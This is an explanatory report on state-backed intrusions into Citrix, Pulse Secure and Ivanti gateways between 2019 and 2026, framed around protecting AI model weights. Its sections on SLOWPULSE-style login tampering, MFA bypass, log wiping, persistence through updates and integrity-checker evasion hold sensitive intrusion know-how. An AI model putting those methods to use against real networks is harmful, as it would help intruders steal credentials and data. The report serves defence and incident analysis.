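# State exploitation of Citrix, Pulse Secure and Ivanti remote-access gateways, and what it means for protecting AI model weights

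## What a remote-access gateway does and why attackers want it

A remote-access gateway is an internet-facing device that authenticates remote users and connects them to an organisation's internal systems. Staff who work from home or travel use it to reach files, applications and desktops that have no public address. Like firewalls and routers, it is an edge device, an appliance at the border between an internal network and the internet.

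Since 2019, state-backed groups have repeatedly broken into gateways made by Citrix, Pulse Secure and Ivanti. The same kind of device can stand between the internet and a company's most valuable AI models, so these break-ins are relevant to protecting model weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does, so anyone who copies them can run the model.

### One login, step by step

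When an engineer works from home, her laptop connects to the gateway over the public internet, through a browser or a small client program. The connection is an SSL VPN, a remote-access connection that uses the same encryption as web traffic. The gateway decrypts what she sends, so anything she typed is readable there.

She enters a username and password. In most set-ups the gateway has no staff list of its own, so it forwards her details to the organisation's identity system, often Microsoft's Active Directory, a central database of accounts and permissions. The gateway commonly needs its own account, called a service account, to query that database, and it stores that account's password. With federated login, the gateway instead redirects her browser to a separate identity provider, which checks her password and sends back a signed statement of who she is. Her password never passes through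 the gateway, so an attacker on the gateway has less to steal.

Next, she goes through multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code, a tap on a phone or a hardware key. Once she passes, the gateway issues a session token, a value that her laptop attaches to every later request to prove that it comes from the same user. Without the token, she would have to log in again at each click. Until the session ends, the gateway checks the token instead of her password and second proof.

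Finally, the gateway opens a connection to the internal network. It may give the laptop an address on that network, as if it were plugged in at the office, or it may relay only one application or one remote desktop. The security firm Field Effect lists both functions among the common uses of Citrix's NetScaler devices, along with federated authentication and load balancing (spreading web traffic over several servers).

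Organisations with much to lose tend to prefer the narrower arrangement. Their staff may work on thin clients, computers that show and control a remote session but store no working data. Or they may use remote development environments, where the programmer's editor runs on the laptop while the code, data and processors stay on a server inside the network. A stolen laptop exposes very little. But in a conventional design, the session still enters the network through the gateway.

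### What a captured gateway yields

*A Series of Unauthenticated Events* (Adair, 2026) gives an unusually full account of an October 2026 intrusion in which the security firm Volexity found an unidentified attacker on a customer's fully updated Ivanti gateway. None of the attacker's steps required deceiving an employee. Starting on 3 October, the attacker extracted the credentials stored on the device, including domain credentials that it used for directory queries. It used a compromised service account to search Active Directory for local administrator passwords and for BitLocker recovery keys, which unlock encrypted Windows disks. It also recorded directory traffic passing through the gateway, copied the device's configuration, and read the device's login records to find valid usernames.

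Attackers can also steal passwords as staff type them into the gateway. *Check Your Pulse* (Perez, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a report for the security firm Mandiant, described attackers who had altered the login code on Pulse Secure gateways. Some versions of the altered code recorded usernames and passwords. Others accepted a secret password chosen by the attackers and skipped the second factor. An attacker who can change a gateway's code can therefore bypass any MFA that the gateway itself enforces.

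Attackers also want session tokens, which they can sometimes get without controlling the device. Splunk's *CitrixBleed 2* analyzes a 2025 NetScaler flaw that exposed leftover fragments of the gateway's memory to outsiders who had not logged in. Those fragments could include plaintext passwords, live session tokens, and tokens belonging to administrators of the whole appliance. Anyone who presents a stolen token takes over its session without seeing an MFA prompt, because the real user already answered it. Installing the vendor's fix does not invalidate stolen tokens, so Splunk also tells administrators to terminate all open sessions.

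A compromised gateway also gives an attacker a position inside the network. In each Pulse Secure intrusion that Perez and colleagues studied, the earliest trace of the attacker led back to the gateway's range of internal addresses. To other machines on the network, the intruder looked like an employee working remotely. The attackers then used genuine passwords to move to other systems, which is known as lateral movement. How far an intruder gets depends heavily on segmentation, which means dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest.

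### Why intrusions go unnoticed

Vendors sell these gateways as appliances with a closed operating system. Customers manage them through an administration page and usually cannot install the endpoint-monitoring software that watches laptops and servers for suspicious programs. On the device itself, investigators must rely mainly on the logs and the vendor's integrity checker, which compares the appliance's files with a known good list. An attacker with full control of the gateway can interfere with both.

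The October 2026 attacker got past both. According to Adair, the intruder deleted the evidence from the gateway's logs and sent commands inside encrypted web requests. The attacker left no web shell (a small program planted on the device to receive commands) to find. The integrity checker missed the intrusion because it looks for altered files on disk. Zorz (2026) reported in *Attackers chained three Ivanti zero-days to gain root* that the attacker changed program code only in memory and restored the stored configuration afterwards. Volexity worked out what had happened from memory images, disk images and crash records collected with Ivanti's help, which few customers could do alone.

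Logs can also lack detail from the start. According to Splunk, the detailed records that would show the 2025 NetScaler flaw leaking memory require settings that are off by default. On the Pulse Secure devices, attackers had cleaned the logs and made changes that survived ordinary software upgrades, a form of persistence (the ability to keep access after a restart, update or reset).

Evidence from outside the gateway has been more reliable. Volexity's investigation began with suspicious activity at a customer whose network it was monitoring. Perez and colleagues suggested comparing the identity system's login records with the gateway's. If the identity system logged a failure and the gateway logged a success for the same attempt, something on the gateway is falsifying the result. This comparison takes little effort, but it works only if the organisation keeps both sets of logs somewhere the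 intruder cannot reach.

The device also has to be reachable from anywhere, at all hours, by people it has not yet identified. Thorpe (2026), in *Inside the Infrastructure*, found that probing of Ivanti Connect Secure rose to roughly 100 times its usual level between 21 and 28 January 2026. One conspicuous operation involved more than 34,000 sessions, while another spread its probes over about 6,000 internet addresses, which makes them harder to detect. Probes are not break-ins, but they do mean that strangers are compiling lists of gateways long before most owners have any reason to worry.

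### Product names, owners and numbers

Citrix renamed its NetScaler products and later restored the NetScaler name. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities impacting Citrix NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* (2026) notes that these two products were formerly called Citrix ADC and Citrix Gateway, so older advisories may use those names. An application delivery controller (ADC) distributes traffic among servers and can also act as a remote-access gateway.

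Pulse Secure began as the remote-access business of Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, and became a separate company when Juniper sold it. Ivanti, a business software company, later bought Pulse Secure, and Perez and colleagues described Ivanti as its parent company in April 2021. The main product, Pulse Connect Secure, is now called Ivanti Connect Secure, so reports on "Pulse Secure" and "Ivanti" gateways cover the same product line at different times.

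Estimates of how many of these devices face the internet depend on what is counted. Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable machines, was tracking more than 23,000 IP addresses with signs of NetScaler on 28 September 2026, according to Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*. Nearly 22,000 were ADC appliances and just over 1,500 were Gateway instances. Six months earlier, the scanning company Censys counted 173,000 exposed web properties, according to its *March 26 Advisory* (2026). A single IP address can host many web properties, which explains at least part of the gap. Shadowserver's figure is the better guide to the number of devices, though some ADC appliances only balance traffic and admit no remote staff. The figure may also be lower than normal, because security agencies and suppliers had been telling customers that week to shut their NetScalers down.

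The public figure for Ivanti is older and less precise. SecurityWeek's *Network Security* page reports that Shadowserver found "thousands" of exposed Ivanti appliances likely to be vulnerable to a flaw disclosed in 2024. That count excludes devices already updated, so the total number of exposed appliances at the time must have been higher.

### Zero-days, n-days and the question of who did it

Each publicly known software flaw gets a CVE number, an identifier that begins with the year it was reserved. Whether a customer could have prevented an attack depends on whether a fix was available at the time. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor has released a fix. An n-day is one that they exploit after a fix exists, on devices that nobody has updated.

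The NetScaler attacks of September 2026 began as zero-days. *Citrix NetScaler exploitation began days before public notification* (Jones, 2026) reported that customers needed to look for signs of intrusion before installing the update, because it might not clean a device that attackers had already entered. An earlier NetScaler flaw from the same summer, CVE-2026-8452, shows the n-day pattern. Citrix fixed it on 30 June and described its effect as denial of service, meaning that an attacker could knock the device offline. According to Field Effect, the research firm watchTowr then showed in a laboratory that the flaw allowed remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run commands on the device over the network. *Previously patched Citrix NetScaler flaw exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-8452)* (Markovic, 2026) reported that attackers were planting web shells by 27 August, days after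 exploit code became public. NHS England's *Active Exploitation of Citrix NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway Vulnerability (CVE-2026-8452)* rated further exploitation as almost certain. Customers had had about eight weeks to update, but Citrix's original description gave them some reason to treat the update as less urgent.

The October 2026 Ivanti case falls between the two categories. Zorz reports that Ivanti had itself found part of the flaw and fixed it in a July release, but was still adapting the fix for older supported versions when the attacks came. The victim in Volexity's investigation had installed every update available for its version and was still exposed, so for that customer the flaw was effectively a zero-day.

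Identifying the attacker is harder than dating the flaw. Analysts group intrusions that share tools, infrastructure and habits, then label the cluster. Mandiant gives UNC numbers to clusters it has not yet assigned to a named group, and APT numbers (for "advanced persistent threat") to groups it knows well enough to name. Volexity has its own series beginning with UTA, so one set of attackers can have several names. "China-nexus" is a looser label. It means that evidence links the activity to China but does not identify an agency or show that the government ordered it.

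The wording of an attribution shows how confident the analysts are. In 2021 Perez and colleagues at Mandiant wrote that they "suspect" a cluster called UNC2630 of working for the Chinese government, and said it may have ties to APT5, a Chinese espionage group. They saw strong similarities to APT5's intrusions of 2014 and 2015, and an outside party had evidence of a connection, but Mandiant could not confirm the link on its own. They declined to name a sponsor for UNC2717, a second cluster that was also attacking Pulse Secure gateways.

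Analysts also grade their confidence in a judgement by how good the evidence for it is. In its October 2026 findings, Volexity had high confidence that the attacker was preparing for lateral movement, because it had watched the groundwork. It had low confidence that the motive was criminal rather than espionage, a view based on the choice of target, as Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of new Ivanti bug being exploited*, also reported. Press accounts are often vaguer. Jones (2026), in *Mass exploitation of Citrix NetScaler*, attributed the September attacks to "suspected state-linked actors", which names no state or group.

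Attributing an intrusion to a state does not mean that only that state exploited the flaw. Tenable's *Edge infrastructure under siege* identifies twelve vulnerabilities that state-sponsored and criminal groups exploited independently. If a government blames a state for breaking into a ministry's gateway, a company using the same vulnerable model may have been breached by a ransomware gang, or by both the gang and the state.

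## Citrix, 2019 to 2020: CVE-2019-19781 and the month without a patch

During 2020, Chinese and Russian state-backed groups exploited the same flaw in Citrix's gateways. So did cryptocurrency miners and at least one unidentified attacker. Citrix disclosed the flaw, CVE-2019-19781, on 17 December 2019 and took until 24 January 2020 to fix it in every supported version. For most of that time customers had only a workaround, a change to the device's settings that blocks the attack without repairing the software.

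### An old error in a device with a new job

The flaw was a path traversal error. A web server is supposed to refuse requests that point outside permitted folders. Citrix's software did not, so a visitor who had not logged in could reach scripts in restricted folders. By combining this error with other small weaknesses, the visitor could make the appliance run commands. Citrix rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

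*Kwetsbaar door software* (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid, 2021), the Dutch Safety Board's investigation of the episode, found that the flaw had been in the core of the product for more than ten years. NetScaler developed the device in 1997 to help firms such as Google and Amazon use their hardware more efficiently. Citrix bought the company in 2005 and gradually added a firewall, VPN connections and user authentication. The device, originally a traffic distributor, became the entrance to many internal networks but kept its original components. By the time of the disclosure, about 80% of Dutch central government organisations used it.

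### From workaround to patch

On 5 and 6 December 2019, three parties separately reported the flaw to Citrix. All three used the same demonstration, and one warned that others already knew about it. Citrix estimated that patches would take months, because the flaw affected many versions and only one team could test and validate the fixes, one version at a time. It decided to publish a workaround first.

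Publishing the workaround before a patch risked helping attackers, who could infer where the flaw lay from what the workaround blocked. Within a week, one of the people who had reported the flaw published further details. Citrix had weighed this risk and decided that warning customers was more important. Since a working method of attack was already circulating, the alternative was to leave customers exposed for months without telling them.

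Many customers missed the warning. Citrix sells mostly through partners, and it had contact details for only about a tenth of the organisations using its software, some of which were for a receptionist or a purchasing department. It sent some 124,000 emails to about 36,000 organisations between 17 and 24 January, a month after the disclosure. A worldwide scan on 8 January had found roughly 60,000 servers running the product, of which about 40,000 still looked vulnerable.

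Other customers knew about the workaround but delayed applying it. The Safety Board describes a Dutch government body whose IT department was short of staff and already planning to replace its Citrix systems, so it did not prioritise the workaround. Attackers got in, and the organisation had to switch the systems off.

On 10 January, a group of researchers posted working exploit code on GitHub without consulting Citrix. A security company posted its own version the next day, and instructional videos appeared on YouTube. By 15 January, Dutch media were reporting break-ins at a hospital and a municipality. Citrix released its first patches on 19 January and the last on 24 January, though it had expected to need until the end of the month. Working exploit code was therefore public for nine to fourteen days before a patch was available, depending on the software version.

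The flaw was a zero-day until those patches arrived. But a Citrix customer who had applied the workaround correctly in December was very probably safe, unlike a fully updated Ivanti customer in October 2026.

### The Dutch advice to switch off

In January 2020, Dutch organisations experienced the disruption of working without a gateway. On 12 and 13 January, the country's civilian and military intelligence services, the AIVD and the MIVD, detected suspicious traffic from a foreign state's hackers to the central government. They recognised it because they were already covertly monitoring the infrastructure the hackers used. This is stronger evidence of who was responsible than a resemblance between tools or habits, although the Safety Board's account refers only to "a state actor" and doesn't name the country.

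The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NL) advised organisations on 16 January to consider switching off their Citrix servers. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house of parliament, two ministers gave three reasons: Citrix could not promise a full fix in the very near future, NCSC-NL doubted that the workaround was reliable, and some organisations had still not applied it properly.

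The second reason was weak. Citrix had announced on 16 January that the workaround failed on certain older versions, but it withdrew the announcement a day later and said the workaround worked on every version if customers completed all the steps. The Safety Board concluded that NCSC-NL had overlooked the correction. The Dutch security firm Fox-IT also said publicly that there was no reason to think the workaround would fail.

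On 17 January the AIVD wanted every Citrix server switched off, while NCSC-NL wanted each organisation to weigh its own risks. The ministers sided with the AIVD. According to their first letter to the Tweede Kamer (2020), a government body could keep its servers running only if switching them off would have disproportionate consequences, for instance for health or safety, and if it also added enough monitoring and protection and could isolate the systems from the rest of its network.

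Of the 56 central government organisations that used Citrix, 42 switched it off, as did about 80% of the 150 to 200 municipalities that used it. The lower house and Schiphol airport had already done so after the previous day's milder advice.

For many offices, the only effect was that staff could not work from home. The Safety Board found more serious disruption elsewhere. Some municipalities could not pay out social benefits. Hospital patients could not open their electronic records, and some hospitals lost contact with other hospitals. One government organisation had identified 60 to 70% of what depended on its Citrix servers before the shutdown, but afterwards none of its digital processes worked. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy left its servers on, because food inspectors could not have worked without them and meat production would have stopped.

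Most ministries had all their systems running again by 31 January. The same advice would have been far more disruptive two months later, when most office staff were at home because of the pandemic. Security agencies gave similar advice about NetScaler devices in September 2026.

Whether the shutdown was worth it depends on when an organisation had applied the workaround. Switching off probably added little protection for those that had applied it in December, but for those that had waited until after the exploit code came out, it at least cut the connection to any intruder already on the device. Organisations could not easily judge this themselves because the authorities did not tell them about the intelligence behind the advice. Several told the Safety Board that they believed they had taken every recommended measure but switched off anyway because they felt pressure from above.

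### Patched devices with intruders still inside

The patches closed the flaw but did not remove attackers who had already used it to get in. NCSC-NL warned in *Advice on installation of patches Citrix ADC and Citrix Gateway servers* (2020) that "patching is only effective if your network has not been compromised". It advised organisations that had not applied the workaround by 9 January to assume that someone had broken in. Many organisations turned to specialist firms for forensic investigations, but those firms were fully occupied with their existing clients.

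The warning was justified. In July 2020, Fox-IT's *A Second Look at CVE-2019-19781 (Citrix NetScaler / ADC)* (2020) reported on devices that still contained attackers' backdoors. Owners had patched 54% of these devices and so had reason to think the devices were safe. At least 25 Dutch servers were still compromised. The Safety Board, citing the newspaper de Volkskrant, says the affected organisations included a pharmaceutical company and a maker of watermarks for banknotes.

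One attacker took particular care to stay hidden. In *Vigilante Deploying Mitigation for Citrix NetScaler Vulnerability While Maintaining Backdoor*, Ballenthin and Madeley (2020) described a program they named NOTROBIN. They worked for FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, and had analysed dozens of successful attacks on Citrix devices. In some, the intruder first deleted cryptocurrency miners that earlier attackers had installed. Miners use nearly all of a device's processing power, so an administrator is likely to notice them. The intruder then installed NOTROBIN, which checked several times a second for files left by anyone else exploiting the flaw and deleted them before they could run. It spared files that carried a secret key, so its owner could still get in.

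On one device that several attackers had already broken into, NOTROBIN arrived on 12 January and blocked more than a dozen further attempts over the next three days. FireEye recovered nearly 100 different keys and never found the same copy of the program at two clients, so discovering one key did not help defenders or rival attackers open other devices.

Ballenthin and Madeley suspected that the attacker was collecting access for a later campaign, but they had not seen anyone return to use it. They did not link NOTROBIN to any state. A stock of hidden entry points would be as useful to a criminal who sells access as to an intelligence service.

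### APT41's campaign

On 20 January, the day after Citrix released its first patches, the Chinese group APT41 started probing Citrix devices. FireEye regards APT41 as a state-sponsored espionage group whose members also steal for their own profit. Glyer, Perez and colleagues (2020) reported in *This Is Not a Test* that the group tried to break into more than 75 FireEye customers between 20 January and 11 March. That total counts attempts through Citrix devices, Cisco routers and Desktop Central, Zoho's program for managing office computers, so it does not show how many customers were attacked through Citrix alone.

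The campaign came in waves:

| Dates in 2020 | What FireEye observed |
|---|---|
| 20–21 January | Harmless test commands, to learn whether a Citrix device was vulnerable and what kind of system it ran |
| 23 January–1 February | A lull, which FireEye linked to the Lunar New Year holiday |
| 1 February | Commands that made Citrix devices download a file, probably a backdoor |
| 2–19 February | No activity at FireEye's customers |
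| 21 February | A break-in to a Cisco router at a telecommunications organisation |
| 24–25 February | A sharp rise in attacks on Citrix devices, almost identical to those of 1 February |
| From 8 March | Attacks on Zoho's software at more than a dozen customers, with at least five compromised |

FireEye noted that the February pause coincided with China's first COVID-19 quarantines, but said the group may have been active where FireEye could not see it. APT41 did not try to install anything on a Citrix device until 1 February, eight days after Citrix released the last patches. By then the flaw was an n-day, and the customers still at risk had gone more than six weeks without applying the workaround or the patch.

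The targets were in 20 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia and Australia. They belonged to 19 sectors, including government, defence, banking, healthcare, pharmaceuticals, higher education and high technology. Glyer and colleagues could not tell whether APT41 had scanned the whole internet or picked its victims, but they thought it more likely that the group had picked them. They found that the group sent its Citrix attacks only to Citrix devices, which suggests it was working from a list compiled earlier.

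Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, instead thought the campaign was "more opportunistic", an attempt to gain footholds in many organisations with little effort. Its data showed a first wave of attacks against several American universities, an American healthcare organisation and an Irish consulting firm. The second wave hit a Colombian university, an Austrian manufacturer, an American state government and one of the universities from the first wave.

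Each company could see only its own customers' data, so neither could settle the question. Both readings could also be true, because a group with a list of Citrix devices could attack all of them and then decide which footholds to use. Unit 42's reading is more worrying for a company that expects to escape notice because it is small or obscure.

Unit 42 also obtained the file that FireEye had seen the devices download but had not recovered. It was a backdoor, which Unit 42 named Speculoos. The attackers had built it for FreeBSD, the operating system Citrix's appliances run on, and malware for that family of systems is rare. Speculoos contacted its operators through an encrypted connection disguised as a visit to a Microsoft login page. It sent them a description of the device, then let them run commands, copy files in either direction and stop other programs. It had no built-in persistence,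 so the attackers would have had to add that separately.

Glyer and colleagues at FireEye had seen only publicly available malware in the campaign. But Speculoos was built for these appliances, which shows that APT41 had prepared specifically for them, even if it chose its victims loosely.

The link to APT41 rests on FireEye's analysis, which cites the group's known habits, including its frequent use of a commercial program to disguise its tools. Unit 42 adopted the attribution after finding matching activity. FireEye stated it without reservation, but it is a private company's judgement. FireEye said the motive was unknown, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybercriminal syndicate redoubles espionage efforts*. HC3's *APT41 Citrix and Zoho Attacks on Healthcare* (2020), a warning from the US health department, noted that members of the group also hack for money off duty. The United States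 charged five APT41 hackers in September 2020, according to the health-sector briefing *Chinese State-Sponsored Cyber Activity* (2020).

### APT29 and the vaccine researchers

On 16 July 2020, the British, American and Canadian governments warned that the Russian group APT29, also known as Cozy Bear, had been targeting organisations developing COVID-19 vaccines. UCLA's *Malicious Activity Targeting COVID-19 Research Vaccine Development* reproduces the advisory's description of the method. The group scanned its targets' internet addresses for known weaknesses, then used exploits that others had published, including ones for the Citrix flaw CVE-2019-19781, CVE-2019-11510 in Pulse Secure gateways, and flaws in Fortinet and Zimbra products. It also sent deceptive emails to obtain logins.

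The attribution is much firmer than the one for APT41's campaign. *Advisory* (2020), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called APT29 "almost certainly part of the Russian intelligence services". IPWatchdog reported that "almost certain" meant at least 95% confidence. Canada's signals intelligence agency and the US National Security Agency agreed with the assessment. Chemistry World reported that a spokesman for President Putin denied any Russian involvement.

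The governments were more cautious about theft, and their judgments concerned only what the attackers intended. Britain's NCSC judged it "highly likely" that APT29 intended to steal vaccine research. CSE (2020), the Canadian agency, wrote "very likely", and the NSA wrote "likely". The advisory says that published exploits had gained APT29 initial footholds, but a foothold on a gateway does not necessarily give access to a laboratory's data, and the Citrix flaw was only one of the examples listed. The advisory therefore does not prove that Russia stole vaccine research through a Citrix gateway. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets* records that officials suggested at the time that the attacks had not been hugely successful.

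## Pulse Secure, 2019 to 2021: stolen passwords and altered login code

The Pulse Secure flaw that APT29 used in 2020, CVE-2019-11510, was more than a year old. Pulse Secure learned of it in March 2019 and released a fix on 24 April, according to SecurityWeek (2020). The flaw, which had the maximum severity score of 10, let attackers read files stored on the gateway without logging in, and some of those files contained passwords in plain text. Updating the gateway stopped attackers from reading files, but any passwords they had already copied still worked.

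In 2020 and 2021, suspected Chinese groups altered the login code on Pulse Secure gateways so that it recorded new passwords and let the intruders in without a valid one.

### Passwords that outlived the patch

Two researchers from the security firm DEVCORE presented the 2019 flaw at conferences that August. Tenable's *US Cybersecurity Agency CISA Alert* says attackers started using it soon after exploit code became public. On 24 August, four months after the fix, the scanning company Bad Packets counted more than 14,500 servers that were still vulnerable, according to *Continued Exploitation of Pulse Secure VPN Vulnerability*, a January 2020 alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

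By April 2020 CISA had investigated several break-ins at government bodies and companies. In some, attackers had used stolen Active Directory passwords months after the victim updated its gateway. CISA's *Continued Threat Actor Exploitation Post Pulse Secure VPN Patching* describes an experiment to find out what the flaw exposed. The agency connected a gateway to a small test network and made sure the device did not save the domain administrator's password. CISA could still extract that password, which gives control of every account on the network. It also recovered the passwords of the gateway's own administrator and of an ordinary user who had opened a remote desktop through the device.

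With a valid password, an intruder could log in through the patched gateway like any employee. Antivirus and endpoint-monitoring software did not detect this because the accounts and remote-access tools were legitimate. After failing 30 times to get further into a victim's network and install ransomware, one attacker tried to sell the passwords. The same attacker did install ransomware at hospitals and US government bodies. CISA advised any organisation that found signs of exploitation to change every Active Directory password, including those for administrator and service accounts.

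Other state-linked or foreign groups were also interested in the flaw. CISA's *Iran-Based Threat Actor Exploits VPN Vulnerabilities* (September 2020) describes one such attacker. Tenable notes that this attacker also used a second Pulse Secure flaw, which allows remote code execution but only after login. Passwords stolen through the first flaw could supply that login. "Iran-based" describes the attacker's location and does not by itself mean that the Iranian government was behind the attacks.

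### The 2021 campaign

On 20 April 2021, Mandiant, Ivanti and CISA announced that intruders had been inside Pulse Secure gateways for months. Some had used CVE-2021-22893, a zero-day that let an attacker run commands on a fully updated device without logging in. Ivanti offered a workaround that turned off two features and blocked known attack requests, but HC3's *Active Exploitation of Pulse Secure Zero-Day Vulnerabilities by Multiple Threat Actors* (2021) warned that it did not work on several older versions. Ivanti did not release the full fix until 3 May.

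Most of the break-ins apparently used flaws that already had fixes, rather than the zero-day. HC3 passed on Pulse Secure's statement that the "vast majority" of recent attacks used CVE-2019-11510 or two flaws from 2020. The company had an interest in saying so, because the claim put most of the responsibility on customers who had not updated. Mandiant's investigators saw both old and new flaws in use, but in many cases could not tell how the attackers had first got in, because the attackers had deleted the evidence or later updates had overwritten it.

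Perez and colleagues at Mandiant distinguished two clusters of activity. UNC2630 attacked US defence contractors from at least August 2020 until March 2021. UNC2717 attacked government agencies around the world between October 2020 and March 2021, and Mandiant also found it at a European organisation that March. CISA's *Exploitation of Pulse Connect Secure Vulnerabilities* (2021) dates the earliest activity to June 2020 or before but does not name the group responsible.

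Mandiant first counted 12 malware families, or distinct kinds of malicious program, on the gateways. In May, *Re-Checking Your Pulse* (Perez, Jones and colleagues, 2021) added four more, all used by UNC2630: BLOODMINE, BLOODBANK, CLEANPULSE and RAPIDPULSE. The attackers had designed all 16 for Pulse Secure devices.

| Main function | Malware families |
|---|---|
| Changing the login check | SLOWPULSE |
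| Collecting passwords | RADIALPULSE, PACEMAKER, PULSEJUMP, BLOODBANK |
| Running commands, or reading and writing files | SLIGHTPULSE, PULSECHECK, ATRIUM, STEADYPULSE, HARDPULSE, RAPIDPULSE |
| Searching, cleaning or suppressing logs | BLOODMINE, THINBLOOD, CLEANPULSE |
| Surviving updates | QUIETPULSE |
| Possibly weakening encryption (unconfirmed) | LOCKPICK |

Few criminals would put this much effort into one brand of gateway. But Mandiant could not assign every malware family to a cluster of activity, and it thought several groups had probably written or shared the programs.

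### How the altered login code worked

SLOWPULSE was a set of small changes to the gateway's own login software, and Mandiant found four versions. In the first, the gateway still sent the typed password to the organisation's identity system, which rejected it. The altered code then compared the password with a secret one chosen by the attackers and, if they matched, changed the rejection to an acceptance. It did the same to replies from the system that checked the second factor. Everyone else's logins succeeded or failed as usual, so staff had no reason to notice.

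The second version wrote usernames and passwords to a file for the attackers to collect, but did not itself let anyone in. The third accepted the secret password without checking with the identity system. This weakens the log comparison that Mandiant recommended, because these logins leave no refusal in the identity system's records. Defenders would also have to look for gateway logins with no matching entry there.

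The fourth version made one login step always succeed. Mandiant believed this step was the second-factor check, though it never recovered an altered file. The attackers had restored the original code after using the altered version. Investigators worked out what the change did from the tools that made and reversed it.

Other programs collected passwords without changing how the gateway checked logins. RADIALPULSE saved what staff typed into a login page, and PACEMAKER searched the gateway's memory for usernames and passwords. In August 2021 CISA published analyses of more files from these devices. SecurityWeek reported that one of the files was built to intercept MFA based on digital certificates. Certificates are harder to steal than typed codes, but they offer less protection when an intruder controls the device that checks them.

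### Surviving updates and resets

The attackers tampered with Pulse Secure's update procedure so that their code would survive an upgrade. The gateway unpacks the new version alongside the old one and then restarts into it. In the intrusions Mandiant studied, an altered update file copied a web shell into the new version before the restart. The malware QUIETPULSE checked every two minutes for a newly unpacked update and inserted itself into it. It also edited an integrity-checking script in the new version to report success where it should have reported failure.

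Perez and colleagues advised customers to update from the device's console instead of its web page, because the console procedure does not run the altered file.

Ivanti had released a separate integrity checker on 31 March 2021, but it could not scan the gateway's rollback partition. After an update, the gateway keeps the old version of its software on this part of the disk so that an administrator can restore it. A customer who updated before running the checker could therefore get a clean result from a device that attackers had previously controlled. A second update would overwrite the old version, along with the evidence. Attackers found other ways to evade integrity checks on the renamed product in 2024 and 2025.

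Accounts differ on what a factory reset achieved. *Suspected Chinese hackers targeted U.S. and European agencies and companies* (Suderman, 2021) reported a warning from Charles Carmakal, a senior Mandiant executive, that the intruders could stay hidden even if a customer reset or upgraded the software. CISA said that a reset would remove malicious code from the gateway but might leave the attacker in the network, because stolen passwords would still work. CISA's account is more specific, and CISA relied on resets in its own instructions to federal agencies. On either account, a customer who reset the gateway but kept the old passwords was still exposed.

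### Intruders who looked like staff

The attackers connected to their web shells through hacked home routers and storage devices in the victim's country, so the traffic looked to the victim like employees working from home. According to Perez and colleagues, they also renamed their own computers to fit the victim's naming scheme, which suggests that they had studied the network closely. Their apparent locations could still expose them. CISA saw the same username active at the same time from two places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them.

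Once inside, the intruders used remote desktop connections and Windows' built-in tools. They relied on the gateway to get back in and did not install backdoors on internal computers, so monitoring software there had little malware to detect. On some valuable servers they created administrator accounts outside the organisation's password-management system, which let them keep access even where passwords changed frequently. They also identified employees who had both an ordinary account and a more powerful one, and after stealing the ordinary account they targeted the other. Mandiant did not know how they matched the two.

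The attackers also reached Microsoft 365 cloud accounts and the host machines that run many virtual servers. On those hosts, they turned on remote login, turned it off when they had finished, and cleared or disabled the logs. They packed sensitive project files into archives named like Windows updates and deleted the archives after taking them. Investigators who arrived months later would often have had trouble working out what the attackers had taken.

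### The clean-up before publication

Between 17 and 20 April 2021, Mandiant watched UNC2630 return to dozens of compromised gateways and remove its web shells. Mandiant published its first report on 20 April. Chinese espionage groups do not usually remove many backdoors from several victims around the time of a disclosure. Perez and colleagues read the clean-up as a sign of "sensitivity to publicity" and concern for operational security.

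They did not say how the group knew to act. A leak is possible, but the attackers also had public warning. When Ivanti released its integrity checker on 31 March, the company said customers had found unusual activity on their gateways. A group that followed the vendor's notices would have known that investigators were getting closer to finding it.

The attackers may have kept a way to regain access after the removal. On at least one device, UNC2630 deleted its web shells but left the code that would reinstall them at the next update. If the owner had responded to the news by installing the fix from the web page, the update would have let the attackers back in. The clean-up also made it harder for other owners to learn that anyone had broken in.

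### The emergency directive

On 20 April CISA issued Emergency Directive 21-03, *Mitigate Pulse Connect Secure Product Vulnerabilities* (2021). It required civilian federal agencies to find every Pulse Connect Secure gateway they used, including those contractors ran for them, and run the integrity checker on each by 5 p.m. on 23 April. Until a fix was available, agencies had to repeat the check every 24 hours or apply Ivanti's workaround. They then had 48 hours to install each new update.

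If the checker found altered or unexpected files, agencies had to disconnect the gateway but leave it powered on so that investigators could copy its memory. CISA could not make the first copy itself because of how Ivanti had configured the software, so agencies needed the vendor's help. Before reconnecting the gateway, they had to finish a forensic analysis, reset the device, update it, and change the password of every account that had passed through it.

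This was much less disruptive than the Dutch response to the Citrix flaw in January 2020, when most government bodies switched their gateways off. Agencies with clean results could keep working, but the approach depended on a reliable checker. The directive required agencies whose software was too old for the checker to update first and check afterwards. CISA explained in its guidance of 27 May that updating first could hide an earlier break-in, so some clean results from April may have been wrong.

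The directive did not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or other national security systems. A Defense Department spokesperson told Nextgov that the department was assessing the potential impact on its networks (*CISA Issues Deadline for Federal Agencies to Address Pulse Secure Vulnerabilities*, 2021). By the end of April, at least five civilian agencies, which CISA did not name, had found signs of possible unauthorised access.

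### How firm the attribution is

In its April report, Mandiant only suspected that UNC2630 worked for China, possibly with ties to APT5, and named no sponsor for UNC2717. In its May report, it assessed that both clusters' spying served Chinese government priorities. By then, Mandiant and the defence company BAE Systems had identified dozens of compromised organisations, a significant number of which APT5 had targeted before.

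The overlap with earlier victims supports a link to APT5, but other Chinese groups could want access to the same defence firms. Mandiant also pointed out that many victims worked in industries that mattered to China's Five-Year Plan. This is weaker evidence, because Mandiant's list of China's priority areas runs from energy and healthcare to sports and culture, so many large organisations would fit it. Mandiant did not merge either cluster into APT5. The Record's *Chinese hackers used Pulse Secure VPN zero-day to breach US defense contractors* called at least one of the groups "confirmed" Chinese, which was stronger than Mandiant's wording in April.

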